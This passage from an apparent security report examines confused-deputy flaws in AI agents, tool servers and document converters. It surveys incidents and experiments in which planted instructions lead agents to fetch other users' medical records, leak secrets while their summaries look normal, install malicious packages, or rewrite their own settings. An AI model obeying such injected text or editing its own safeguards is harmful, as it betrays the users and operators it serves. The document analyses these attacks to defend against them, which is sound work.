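Docling, another document library, had similar errors in three places. According to OSV's *GHSA-q29v-xc37-wh5m* (2026), its HTML reader accepted references to local files if an operator had enabled local fetching, and it failed to keep paths inside the intended folder. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44022* describes how Docling's reader for LaTeX, a typesetting language, let a document copy any file readable by the process into the converted output. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2457* (2026) explains that the supporting package docling-core could turn a file name suggested by a remote server into an unsafe local path. The package also put too few limits on which addresses it would contact.

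Docling's developers fixed both readers in version 2.91.0, improved the HTML reader again in 2.94.0 and corrected docling-core in 2.74.1. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46104* lists the new rules for HTML. The HTML reader always rejects absolute paths, which start at the top of the file system. It accepts relative paths only if the operator has enabled local fetching and the file lies within a chosen folder. For web addresses, it checks both the IP address behind the name and any redirects. Bishop Fox explains that both checks are necessary because an outsider can make an ordinary-looking name point to an internal machine, and a harmless site can redirect the server to one.

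A Word document can contain an image or link to one. Mammoth, which converts Word documents to HTML, followed such links to files on the machine it ran on and included the files' contents in its output. It did not check where a file was or whether it was an image. Snyk's *Directory Traversal Affecting mammoth package* (2025) gives 1.11.0 as the first safe version.

When a flaw of this kind only allows reading, the attacker still needs to see the converted output. A web form that returns the output to the submitter provides it immediately. An outside attacker whose document goes into a company's search index would have to wait for an agent to repeat the output somewhere the attacker could see it.

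### Tool servers that trust the names they receive

Tool servers can have the same flaws as converters, and many also hold credentials. On 20 January 2026, the company Cyata disclosed three flaws in Anthropic's tool server for Git, a system that tracks changes to code. Petri reports that one allowed access outside the folders an operator had approved, another let a caller create a repository anywhere on the machine, and the third was that the server passed callers' arguments to Git without checking them. An attacker who combined them could read or delete files and run code. Anthropic had released fixes in December 2025 that improved validation and removed the tool that created repositories. Developers of other servers may have copied the original flaws, because Anthropic's server was meant as a model for them.

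The mcp-atlassian server connects agents to Atlassian's workplace software. According to Bishop Fox, versions before 0.17.0 let an incoming request specify the address of the Atlassian service and did not verify it. They also accepted unauthenticated connections from the local network, so anyone on that network could redirect the server's outgoing requests. Researchers combined this with path traversal in the attachment downloader to take files from a developer's machine and run code on it. The fix in version 0.17.0 added a list of permitted domains.

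The request forgery vulnerability was in code that handled incoming messages before any tool ran. The attacker did not need to mislead a model, and a check on the model's tool calls would not have detected the attack. Designers who concentrate on what an agent may ask for can miss other ways into the same helper.

### One identity for many clients

A tool server can also contact the right service with a valid credential and still serve the wrong client. The Model Context Protocol guidance gives a detailed example of this kind of confused deputy, a proxy that connects many client programs to an outside service. The attack requires four conditions:

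- The proxy presents the same identity to the outside service, whichever client is using it.
- Client programs can register with the proxy automatically.
- The outside service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember that the user has approved the proxy's identity.
- The proxy does not ask the user to approve each client separately.

Suppose a user approves the proxy while setting up a legitimate program, and an attacker later registers another program. If the attacker gets the user's browser to start an authorization for the new program, the outside service finds the earlier approval and skips its consent screen. The attacker's program then gains access to the user's data. The record of consent is accurate, but it covers the proxy as a whole, so it doesn't distinguish between the two programs. OpenAI's mirror credential caused the same problem by making many workloads look like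 one principal.

#### Consent for each client

Unlike the outside service, the proxy can tell the clients apart, so the protocol requires it to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check that list before contacting the service. The proxy's consent page must name the client, show the permissions requested and display the address that will receive the result. That address must exactly match the one the client registered.

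The proxy must not set the cookie that marks a request as approved until the user has approved it, since otherwise an attacker could bypass the approval page. The protocol's July 2026 version deprecated the form of automatic registration that makes the attack possible, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

#### Tokens for the right server

The protocol also requires a server to reject any token not issued for it. Many access tokens specify their audience, the service that should accept them. A server that ignores the audience might accept a token the user obtained for an unrelated service, so an attacker who compromised one service could use its tokens at others.

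The third remedy forbids a server to forward a client's token to an outside service. According to Bishop Fox, the server can instead use its own credential or exchange the client's token for a more limited one intended for the outside service. The exchange is better at preventing confused deputies if the new token still identifies the user, because the outside service can then apply that user's permissions. If the server uses its own credential, the outside service can identify only the server, so the server must check what each user may do. A developer who follows the rule by giving the server its own credential may therefore create a new privileged helper.

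#### Handles for unfinished work

The current Model Context Protocol has no sessions, so a server that needs to keep track of a shopping cart or an unfinished workflow gives the agent an identifier, called a handle, that the agent returns later as an ordinary tool argument. The protocol's guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that servers tie each handle to a user and identify that user from a verified token, never from information the client supplies.

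If an unguessable handle were enough to grant access, it would work like one of Hardy's capabilities. But a handle that passes through a model's conversation could end up in logs or in messages to other tools, where it would be hard to keep secret.

### A tool that trusts the model's patient number

The security company Quarkslab built a deliberately vulnerable medical assistant to show what happens when a tool takes a user's identity from the model. A patient signs in and asks questions, and the model can call a tool that retrieves medical histories. The tool can access every patient's record and takes the patient number from the model. In the first test, a signed-in patient asked for the history under another patient number and received it.

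Quarkslab then added a sentence to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) restricting the model to the signed-in patient's records. The model now refused the direct request, but it complied when the patient supplied a document with a hidden instruction to retrieve the other record. The test used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024. Newer models might resist that document, but the tool would still return any record a model requested.

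The repair belongs in the tool. Simplified, Quarkslab's original and its two repaired versions work like this:

```
original:     history(patient)  →  return records[patient]

checked:      history(patient)  →  if patient ≠ signed-in user, refuse
                                   otherwise return records[patient]

no argument:  history()         →  return records[signed-in user]
```

Both repairs take the user's identity from the application's login session, which the model cannot change. Quarkslab repeated the hidden-instruction test with the weaker system prompt, and the repaired tool rejected the request. The version that takes no argument is safer where it fits, because the model cannot supply a wrong patient number and so the programmer does not have to remember to check it.

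A doctor's assistant could not use that version because a doctor has many patients. The tool would have to take a patient number and check it against a list of the doctor's patients. An instruction hidden in one patient's file could still lead the model to retrieve another listed patient's record. The check would pass because the doctor is allowed to see both records, as in the case of the personnel manager and the applicant's letter.

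### Meta's account-recovery assistant

In 2026, attackers exploited a similar missing check to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had introduced an AI support assistant in March, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Locked-out users could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not check whether the email address in the request was the one on the account. An attacker could therefore have the link for someone else's account sent to their own address, then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

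The abuse began around 17 April, and Meta discovered it on 31 May. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026) cites a filing with Maine's attorney general that puts the number of people affected at 20,225. Meta's Nebraska letter describes the count of 37 people in that state as an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners. If Meta counted the same way in Maine, the total is also an upper bound. The attackers reportedly took over the Obama White House's account, among others, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*.

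Many reports described hackers tricking a chatbot, but Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. That explanation places the fault where Quarkslab would look for it. The recovery system had the authority to issue a reset link for any account, and it used that authority for people who had no right to the links. The system needed a check that did not depend on the model, although a stricter model might have refused some requests.

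Quarkslab's repair would not have worked here, because a person who is locked out has no login session to compare with the request. The system needs other evidence of ownership, such as control of the email address on file, but some owners have also lost access to their email. A blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) lists relinking a lost address among the tasks Meta wanted the assistant to handle. Automating that task safely would require other proof of ownership, and the attackers had supplied none.

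Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and required the owners of potentially affected accounts to authenticate again. Meta says it will add the missing email check before relaunching the tool and is reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Some users reported losing their accounts two days after the discovery, and The Next Web notes that members of the hackers' channels claimed the method still worked. It is unclear from those reports whether the fix had failed or the attackers were using access they already had.

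### Flaw or deployer's responsibility?

Meta accepted that its system had a bug, but Microsoft did not accept that MarkItDown had one, since the tool behaved as documented. Microsoft's argument is sound when people convert their own files on their own laptops, because the server can't open anything they couldn't open themselves. As with Pandoc, the argument fails if the server runs behind a website that strangers can use.

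The laptop case is also less safe when an agent chooses the addresses, because the agent may take an address from a web page, and the page's author then effectively makes the request. MarkItDown's documentation limits the server to "local trusted agents", but an agent that reads strangers' documents is hard to trust because its model may follow instructions in them.

Keeping a server local prevents other machines from connecting to it directly, but a program on the same machine can still pass on an outsider's request. Microsoft researchers demonstrated this with AutoGen Studio, the company's tool for prototyping agents. Web content opened by a browsing agent could reach a local Model Context Protocol connection and start programs on the machine. OX Security found that a malicious web page could run code on a user's computer through kubectl-mcp-server, a tool server for managing Kubernetes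 clusters. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but the developers of Archon OS, a platform for managing AI agents, dismissed a report that outsiders could steal its stored keys, replying that the program was "just" a local app for now.

OX Security concludes that maintainers are shifting responsibility for their tools' security onto users. It makes a similar complaint about the Model Context Protocol itself, and Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports OX Security's estimate that a design choice exposes up to 200,000 servers to takeover. The dispute is partly about which developer should act. OX Security objects that the protocol provides neither authentication nor confinement when it starts a local server, while the protocol's guidance assigns much of that work to client software. Under that guidance, a client that offers one-click installation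 must show the user the full command and get approval before running it, and should also confine the server.

The vendors have a practical point, because a converter that refused every local file and internal address would be useless to people who need to convert them. Hardy had rejected a ban on file names in other directories for much the same reason. Safer defaults can reduce this conflict between usefulness and security. Docling now leaves local and remote fetching off unless an operator deliberately enables them, as does all2md, a converter designed to treat any document as potentially hostile.

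Vendors' decisions also affect which problems appear in public vulnerability lists. Microsoft released fixes for request forgery in its Azure tool server in March 2026, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026) describes that flaw as letting an authorized attacker gain further privileges. OX Security's finding about MarkItDown has no entry, a difference consistent with Microsoft's claim that MarkItDown adds no privileges of its own. But OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) gives a separate project, Markdownify, a rating of 8.2 out of 10 for a tool server that would fetch any web address an attacker's prompt supplied. A company that checks its software against these lists could therefore receive a warning about Markdownify and none about MarkItDown, even if it had made MarkItDown available to strangers.

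## Surveys of deployed software

Vulnerability lists include only the flaws that people choose to report, so they cannot show how common it is for a flawed converter or tool server to have more authority than its users. Estimating that requires a survey that selects a set of websites, servers or programs in advance and checks each one for the weakness. Researchers published several such surveys in 2026.

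### Install commands for names nobody owned

Many companies publish a file named llms.txt, a plain-text guide to a website or product for AI agents, and some add a longer version named llms-full.txt. The guides often include install commands. In August 2026, the researcher Alon Hertz reported that some of these files named packages or web domains that nobody owned, so anyone could register them. Hertz's firm is Pandex, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*.

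三村 (2026) reports in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* that Hertz began with about 15,000 companies and collected files from 6,214 live domains. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, says the domains belong to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. On 120 of the domains, a file named at least one package or domain that was available to register, and together those files contained 227 install commands. The 120 domains are 1.9 percent of those collected from, and represent at most 0.8 percent of the companies Hertz started with.

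Published accounts differ on some of the other numbers. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* and Heaton, who links to it, put the number of files at 8,265, while 三村 and Tom's Hardware put it at 8,565. The larger number is more likely to be right, because Tom's Hardware quotes Pandex's own text and 三村 gives the most detail. Either way, between 1.4 and 1.5 percent of the files had the problem. 三村 and Tom's Hardware also report 237 claimable references, while Heaton reports 227 install commands. The two numbers may count different things, since a reference to a web domain need not be a command, or one of them may be a copying error.

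The references covered six package registries, including npm and PyPI, as well as expired domains and abandoned addresses on hosting services. Heaton attributes them to ordinary mistakes: a project changes its name, a maintainer abandons it, a writer mistypes a command, or an AI tool drafts the page and invents a plausible name. These mistakes did little harm when people read the documentation, because a developer who got an error would look for the right package.

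Hertz registered some of the available package names and published harmless packages under them that sent a message back when installed. According to 三村, the first message arrived within four minutes from systems that Hertz identified as belonging to a Fortune 500 company, and a message from another such company arrived within the hour. TechRadar reports a few dozen more connections. Hertz has withheld the companies' names while they make repairs, so outsiders can't check the identifications.

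In at least one case, an attacker had already exploited the same kind of mistake. Documentation for agents from Clerk, which provides login software, referred to one of its tools by name, but the tool's package had a different name. A third party registered the tool's name on npm and published code that sent out information about any machine that installed it. npm's command for running tools fetches a package from the registry if the package is not already on the machine, so an agent following the documentation could have run the third party's code. Clerk has since changed the documentation to name the correct package.

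A filter that looks for malicious instructions would find nothing wrong with these files, because the companies wrote them in good faith. If a user asks an agent to set up a vendor's product and the agent runs the command in the vendor's file, whoever registered the name in that command can run code under the user's account, even though neither the user nor the vendor chose that person. The agent has acted as a confused deputy because the name refers to the wrong party, as in npm's mistake over recycled repository names.

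The user does not have to point the agent to the file. Hertz also tested five configurations of leading models with two command-line agents. In some tests, the task mentioned only a vendor's name, and the agent found the official documentation itself and installed a package under one of the unclaimed names.

### Linking the installs to agents

Some earlier experiments could count only downloads. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a 2024 experiment in which Bar Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several language models and recorded the package names they made up. Lanyado published a harmless package under one recurring name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads could have come from people copying a model's answer, and others from automated services that copy or scan new packages.

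Hertz's packages also recorded which process had triggered each install. An operating system tracks which program started which, so code run during an installation can often identify the program that launched the installer. Heaton reports that the records led back to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. This is good evidence that agents run such commands on companies' machines and not only in researchers' tests.

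A process record doesn't show why the agent installed the package. A user may have asked for it by name or approved the command, or the agent may have found the same mistake on a page written for people. Hertz received no message if an agent read the file but didn't run the command, or if a firewall blocked the message. Hertz could therefore count reported installs but not how often agents had the chance to install the package, so the study can't show what share of agents would do so or whether Claude, Codex or Hermes is the most careful.

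Heaton recommends that a person approve every install and calls this the only control that closes the path. That seems too confident, since Heaton also quotes Hertz's view that agents' supervisors trust vendors' documentation as readily as the agents do. A minimum release age, such as pnpm's 24 hours, would have prevented an install four minutes after publication without relying on the supervisor's judgment.

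The sample is also a small and unusual part of the web. *What is actually inside llms.txt*, a report by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, covers 326,267 of these files on .com addresses alone, which is 56 percent of a collection of about 584,000. Hertz's study gives no grounds for assuming that 1.9 percent of those sites, which would be thousands, have the problem. Small sites may neglect their documentation more than large companies do, but they may also have fewer products to install. The files can attract opportunists. In the Common Crawl report, 2.54 percent came from parked domains (names registered without a proper site) that were advertising themselves to agents.

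### Who can call a tool server

Nearly 45 percent of the files in Common Crawl's collection list an endpoint, an address where an agent can connect to a service. The danger of a confused deputy depends on who may call the service and what it is allowed to do.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou et al., 2026) examined authentication in tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. According to the summary in *Delegation Without Trust*, the study covered 7,973 live remote servers, which agents reach over a network. More than 40 percent, or about 3,200, offered tools without any authentication. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without revealing the password, and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

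A server that can't identify its callers can't apply their permissions either, so anyone who finds it can use its tools, though these may not give access to anything private. The 40 percent could include servers that have little need to identify callers, such as one that reports the weather, as well as dangerous ones, such as one that searches a company's email with a stored token.

An authentication survey measures only part of the exposure because it does not cover each server's permissions. To measure those, researchers would have to read the server's code and find out which accounts, files and networks its operator had let it access. Much of that information is private, and a tool's public description may not reveal it. For example, a tool named "search" might read a public index or every document in a company.

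Authentication would not prevent every confused deputy. The office assistant that reveals a colleague's salary can identify the employee who is asking, but its tool server does not check what that employee may see. The survey also leaves out servers that run on the user's own machine.

### What four frameworks leave to the developer

Zhou and colleagues found servers that implemented the rules badly or not at all. *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines what would still be missing if developers followed the rules and used common software as supplied. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for controlling agents' access to tools, so they have a commercial interest in finding gaps.

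The paper assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. The paper derives eight requirements from this test and applies them to three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and to nine identity and delegation standards, including the Model Context Protocol's authorization specification of July 2026.

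| Requirement | Meaning | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Model Context Protocol | Standards that provide it directly, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable delegation | Authority at every step traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly | 3 |
| Attenuation | Each delegation can only narrow the authority | No | No | 2 |
| Bound credentials | A stolen token is useless to any other program | No | Partly | 3 |
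| Short lifetimes | Credentials expire soon after issue | No | Yes | 5 |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | No | Partly | 1 |
| Revocation | Cancelling authority promptly takes effect wherever software enforces it | No | Partly | 0 |
| Audit | A tamper-evident record links each privileged action to its chain of delegation | No | No | 0 |
| Enforcement outside the model | Ordinary software makes the authorization decision | No | Partly | 3 |

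The evidence behind these ratings varies. The study ran LangGraph with a scripted component in place of the model, and improper calls reached the tools. This shows that LangGraph's defaults do not stop such calls, but the test did not measure how often a real model would make them. Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit of three agent frameworks reached the same conclusion about LangGraph's defaults. For CrewAI and AutoGen, the study inspected the code that executes tools, and for the protocol it relied on the specification.

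All four frameworks were vulnerable to the confused deputy problem by default. The study uses "confused deputy" to mean an agent that hostile text has misled into using its legitimate authority for an attacker. This definition would not cover requests without hostile text, such as an employee asking about a colleague's salary, so a framework could pass the study's test and still let a tool server misuse its own access.

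The protocol's ratings need some caution because the paper rates it twice, and the two sets of ratings partly disagree. The table of frameworks, the source of the ratings above, gives the protocol partial credit for rotation and revocation and none for audit. The table of standards gives it partial credit for audit and none for rotation or revocation. Both tables indicate that the protocol does not enforce attenuation, meaning that nothing in it forces an agent to pass on less authority than it has.

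*Delegation Without Trust* argues that the necessary components already exist but that nobody had combined them for agents that delegate to other agents. However, it rates none of the nine standards as directly providing either revocation that reaches every point of enforcement or a complete audit record. A developer who combined all nine might still have to build those parts.

These gaps are in the default settings of the three frameworks, none of which is presented as an authorization system. A company that uses LangGraph can add its own check to every tool, as Quarkslab did in its medical assistant. The study didn't examine companies' installations, so it can't show how many have added such checks.

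### How far one skill can spread

A skill is a set of instructions an agent follows to carry out a particular task. The security company Zenity found that attackers had copied skills on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, and published the copies under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. After the copies had been installed many times, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect login keys, cloud credentials and access tokens and send them out.

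According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, one family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. As with the LiteLLM downloads, the number of people affected may be much smaller. Some users may also have installed a skill before the attackers changed its instructions, and they were at risk only if their copy later updated.

A skill's written instructions can expose a password only if an agent follows them, whereas the malicious Nx packages ran their own code. The model may refuse, or the agent may run somewhere without credentials. Zenity could not say how many people the attackers had robbed. The 1.7 million installs indicate how widely a single change might spread, which is a reason to pin each skill to a version that someone has reviewed.

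A copied skill that behaves well until it is popular would pass a common check that Heaton recommends, which is to see whether an unfamiliar package has a history of downloads and releases. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, which it believes attackers were keeping for later, so the age of a name is little evidence that the package is safe.

Zenity sells security for companies' AI agents, so it benefits when the threat looks large. Fortune (2026) reported on its new $125 million funding round four days before TechRadar covered the skills. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity identified, which supports its judgment that they were harmful but does not confirm the number of victims. Users who had already installed them still had to delete their own copies. Zenity reported dozens of other dangerous or malicious skills, and about 30 percent of the dangerous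 ones used Claude Code and OpenClaw to deliver malware.

### Domains, servers, installs and organisations

Survey results can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. Common Crawl cites two estimates of how many websites publish llms.txt. Sistrix estimates under 0.005 percent of all websites, while Ahrefs found the file on 28 percent of 137,210 domains. The second figure is more than 5,000 times the first, but both could be right because they describe different populations.

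Publishing a file also doesn't mean that an agent will read it. Semrush watched one site's server logs for two months and saw no visits from four well-known AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. This is consistent with Hertz's results, because crawlers gather pages in bulk, whereas a coding agent may fetch a single file to install something. A faulty file on 120 domains might therefore affect thousands of agents or almost none, depending on who uses those companies' products.

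The other units vary just as much in what they represent. One tool server may have a single user or serve a whole company, and a million installs may come from far fewer machines. When organisations are counted, one developer's laptop is enough to put a Fortune 500 company with 100,000 employees on Hertz's list. Incident totals, such as Socket's count of packages infected by Shai-Hulud, use yet another unit. Because the units differ, the share of faulty domains can't meaningfully be multiplied by the share of open servers.

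The rate of successful misuse would be the number of times a requester obtained something they had no right to, divided by the number of requests that could have led to it. For the faulty documentation, the denominator would be the number of times an agent read an install command with an unclaimed name. The companies that operate the agents might be able to count those reads from their logs, but a researcher who scans websites cannot.

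## Controlled experiments on agents and their tools

Unlike a website survey, an experiment lets researchers count how many times an agent encountered a misleading instruction, so they can calculate how often it was misled. But the researchers also choose the agent, the tools and the instruction, so the rate applies to that setup and not to agents in general.

An agent misuses a tool only if the model proposes a call that the requester had no right to make and the software around the model carries it out. Many experiments measure only one of these steps. Some block every call and count proposals, while others give the software a fixed call and check whether it runs.

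### Three frameworks that run what the model proposes

Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher in Chile, examined both questions in June 2026, starting with the software. The study traces a tool call through the public source code of three products, from when the model writes it to when the tool runs. The products are LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and a Stripe toolkit that lets agents issue refunds and manage customers' payments.

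LangChain looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these functions cannot reliably block it. Developers can also add a step that asks a person for approval, though LangChain doesn't include one by default. LlamaIndex works much the same way. If the model names a tool that does not exist, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model and does not treat it as a security event.

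The stakes are highest with Stripe's toolkit because it can move money. It has a list of permitted actions, and the operator can restrict the key it uses to reach the Stripe account. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies.

All three products have a tool exposure list, but none has per-call authorization by default. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability because the products leave the check to the developer who builds on them. The audit excludes the server that Stripe runs itself, which may run further checks on payments.

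### How often models propose unauthorized calls

The missing check would matter less if models never proposed unauthorized calls, so the study compared 27 models on this behavior. Each model received ordinary tasks along with text asking for something the task did not authorize. A trial counted as an attempt if the model issued the unauthorized call or produced a marker string showing it had followed the text. The test system used invented data and blocked outgoing connections, so no attempt could do harm.

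The 12 cheaper models had a mean attempt rate of 60.3 percent, and the 15 flagship models had a mean of 18.9 percent. Rates varied widely within each group. Among the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air made an attempt in every trial, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 98 percent. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 made an attempt in 8.7 percent of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in none, but some others had high rates.

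The study gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups. With so few models and so much variation, a different selection could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller gap. The grouping is also based on price and suitability for heavy traffic, not on knowledge of which models companies use in their agents.

The wording of the hostile text also mattered. In separate runs, Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude demand with one that presented the same action as a necessary part of the user's task.

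| Model | Attempts after a crude demand | Attempts after a task-related one | Paired cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% | 46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% | 70 |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% | 74 |

A test that used only the crude demand would have given Gemma a perfect score. The attempt rate of Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, rose from 32 to 52 percent in English, which could be chance, but fell from 24 to 4 percent in Spanish. Because the attempt rate does not separate refusals from attempts in the wrong format, the Spanish result may reflect either caution or difficulty in writing tool calls. The test ran a compressed version of the model that had to write its calls as plain text, which may have caused such difficulty.

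### One payout call, with and without a check

To test the software on its own, the study replaced the model with a fixed tool call. The call was written to redirect payouts in a mock merchant system to an attacker's account. LangChain's default software ran the call, and the payout account changed. When the same call went through an added check named ScopeGate, the check refused it and the account stayed the same. A companion test showed that LlamaIndex also runs such a call by default.

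ScopeGate compares each call with a policy that the operator writes in advance. In simplified form:

```
decide(tool, arguments):
    refuse if the policy does not list the tool
    refuse if a restricted argument is not on its approved list
    refuse if a payment is not a real number from 0 to the ceiling
    refuse if an action that must not repeat lacks an identifying key
    refuse if any of these checks produces an error
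    otherwise allow
```

The payout call failed the second check because the approved list contained only the merchant's real account. This protection depends on where the list comes from. If the agent could add an account, or if an employee had a model compile the list from old emails, an attacker might influence both the call and the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore excludes model output from every stage of writing and updating the policy.

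The study then tested ScopeGate with 48 calls prepared to get past it. None succeeded, although the same suite had found a bug in an earlier version. That version checked whether a payment exceeded the ceiling, so it accepted a special value meaning "not a number", which does not exceed anything. The repaired version requires a real number within the range.

In another test, GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls. Three other models (Latam-GPT, GLM-4.5 Air and GPT-4o mini) each ran a mock payment agent ten times. All three proposed an unauthorized payout every time, and ScopeGate refused all 30.

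These results show that ScopeGate enforced its policy against the attacks one researcher thought to try. They are weaker evidence of how well a business could work with it. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but a check that wrongly refused one legitimate call in four would still pass ten in a row about 6 percent of the time. A merchant who really had changed banks would also have to wait for the operator to update the list. The same person designed the check, the attacks and the measurements, and all the services were mocks. Others can repeat the tests with the published code, but they would need to write new ones to find weaknesses the original tests missed.

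### From an attempt to a breach

An attempt rate is the share of trials in which a model proposes something unauthorized after reading hostile text. A breach also requires the text to reach the agent in the first place and the software to carry out the call:

breach rate = P(text reaches the agent) × P(model proposes the call, given the text) × P(software runs it, given the proposal)

Suppose, for illustration, that hostile text reaches an agent in one task out of 1,000. If the software runs every call the agent attempts, the cheaper models' mean attempt rate would give about six breaches in 10,000 tasks, and the flagships' mean about two. If a check refuses every call the hostile text prompts, both figures fall to zero. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often models attempt such calls and showed that a check can change whether the software runs them, but did not measure how often hostile text reaches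 agents. The study therefore does not show how often agents suffer breaches in practice.

In some systems, one agent reviews a request before a more privileged agent acts on it. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) measures bypasses of this review with the Judgment Bypass Rate, separately from successful unauthorized actions.

### Silent Egress

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers placed a secret in an agent's working text and asked the agent to summarize a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled. The agent was allowed to make web requests, so if it obeyed, it became a confused deputy for the page's author. The experiment recorded both attempts and outcomes.

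The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The researchers varied where on the page the instruction appeared, whether the link was direct or redirected, and whether the agent had to send the secret whole or in pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and a request reached the server in 423 of the 480 runs (88 percent). The simpler task of sending the secret whole succeeded in 99 percent of runs, compared with 77 percent for sending it in pieces. In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server.

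In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked normal. Researchers who judged safety by the agent's written answers would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

The researchers then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each. Five of their nine conditions allow a clear comparison:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which a request got out |
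|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| A warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the warning and the labels | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted domains, enforced by software | 100% | 0% |

The domain list had no effect on the model, which tried to send the secret every time. The list still worked because ordinary software blocked the request. If the researchers had reported only attempts, their best defence would have looked useless.

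The results for the other filters are harder to interpret. One blocked addresses containing suspicious words, and its list included a word from the researchers' own collection address. Another blocked random-looking strings, and the agent made no attempts while it was in place. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids such strings when monitoring is active. But the filter inspects a request only after the model has written it, so a problem in how the experiment counted attempts seems at least as likely.

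The paper acknowledges that its setup favoured the attacker. The model could see the secret directly, and the basic system prompt contained no safety instructions. The domain test, however, favoured the defence because the attacker's address was not on the permitted list. A real attacker might instead route the secret through a permitted site.

### Microsoft's test of privileged environments

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, a study by Hardik Goel at Microsoft, used a more capable model, GPT-5.1, but far fewer runs. The agent could read and write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a build pipeline. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without protection and ten times with a safeguard suited to it, for 80 runs in total. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent did anything beyond its task.

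| Scenario | Added measure | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the shell when simple file access would do | A shorter list of tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The agent follows instructions hidden in project files | A filter on what it reads | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The agent's commands can reach secrets in the environment | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
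| A pipeline script sends secrets out | A policy check on scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The pipeline scenario most resembles the build systems in the incident reports, and a software check eliminated the leaks in it. Removing the secrets also worked, but it was bound to, since an agent cannot leak a secret that is no longer there. That reliability makes removal attractive to operators, but we learn little about agents from the result.

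The filter on hidden instructions was the least effective measure. With so few runs, the fall from nine to five could be chance, and so could the fall from four to zero. The filter also added almost 54 minutes to the recorded running time because the agent kept trying to work around the missing content. The policy check saved about three and a half minutes by cutting short the agent's exploration. With the shorter tool list, the agent completed six tasks instead of seven, so the list may have made it slightly less useful.

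### Commercial coding agents and a planted file

Researchers at the company Forever Security tested finished products, starting from a real case. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026), its software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following a file in the Downloads folder, of the kind developers normally use to instruct agents about a project. Nobody knew how the file had got there, but the researchers showed that a website can save such a file to that folder without the user's approval.

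Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that OpenAI's Codex installed the package in more than 90 percent of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. They wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, asking it to make a settings change that would expose the user's login token, and it complied about half the time. Because the files asked for different actions, the two percentages can't be used to rank the products fairly.

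As a safeguard, Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Codex also began by changing its own settings, which affected every later session on the computer. As with npm's list of approved install scripts, a control provides little protection if the agent can rewrite it.

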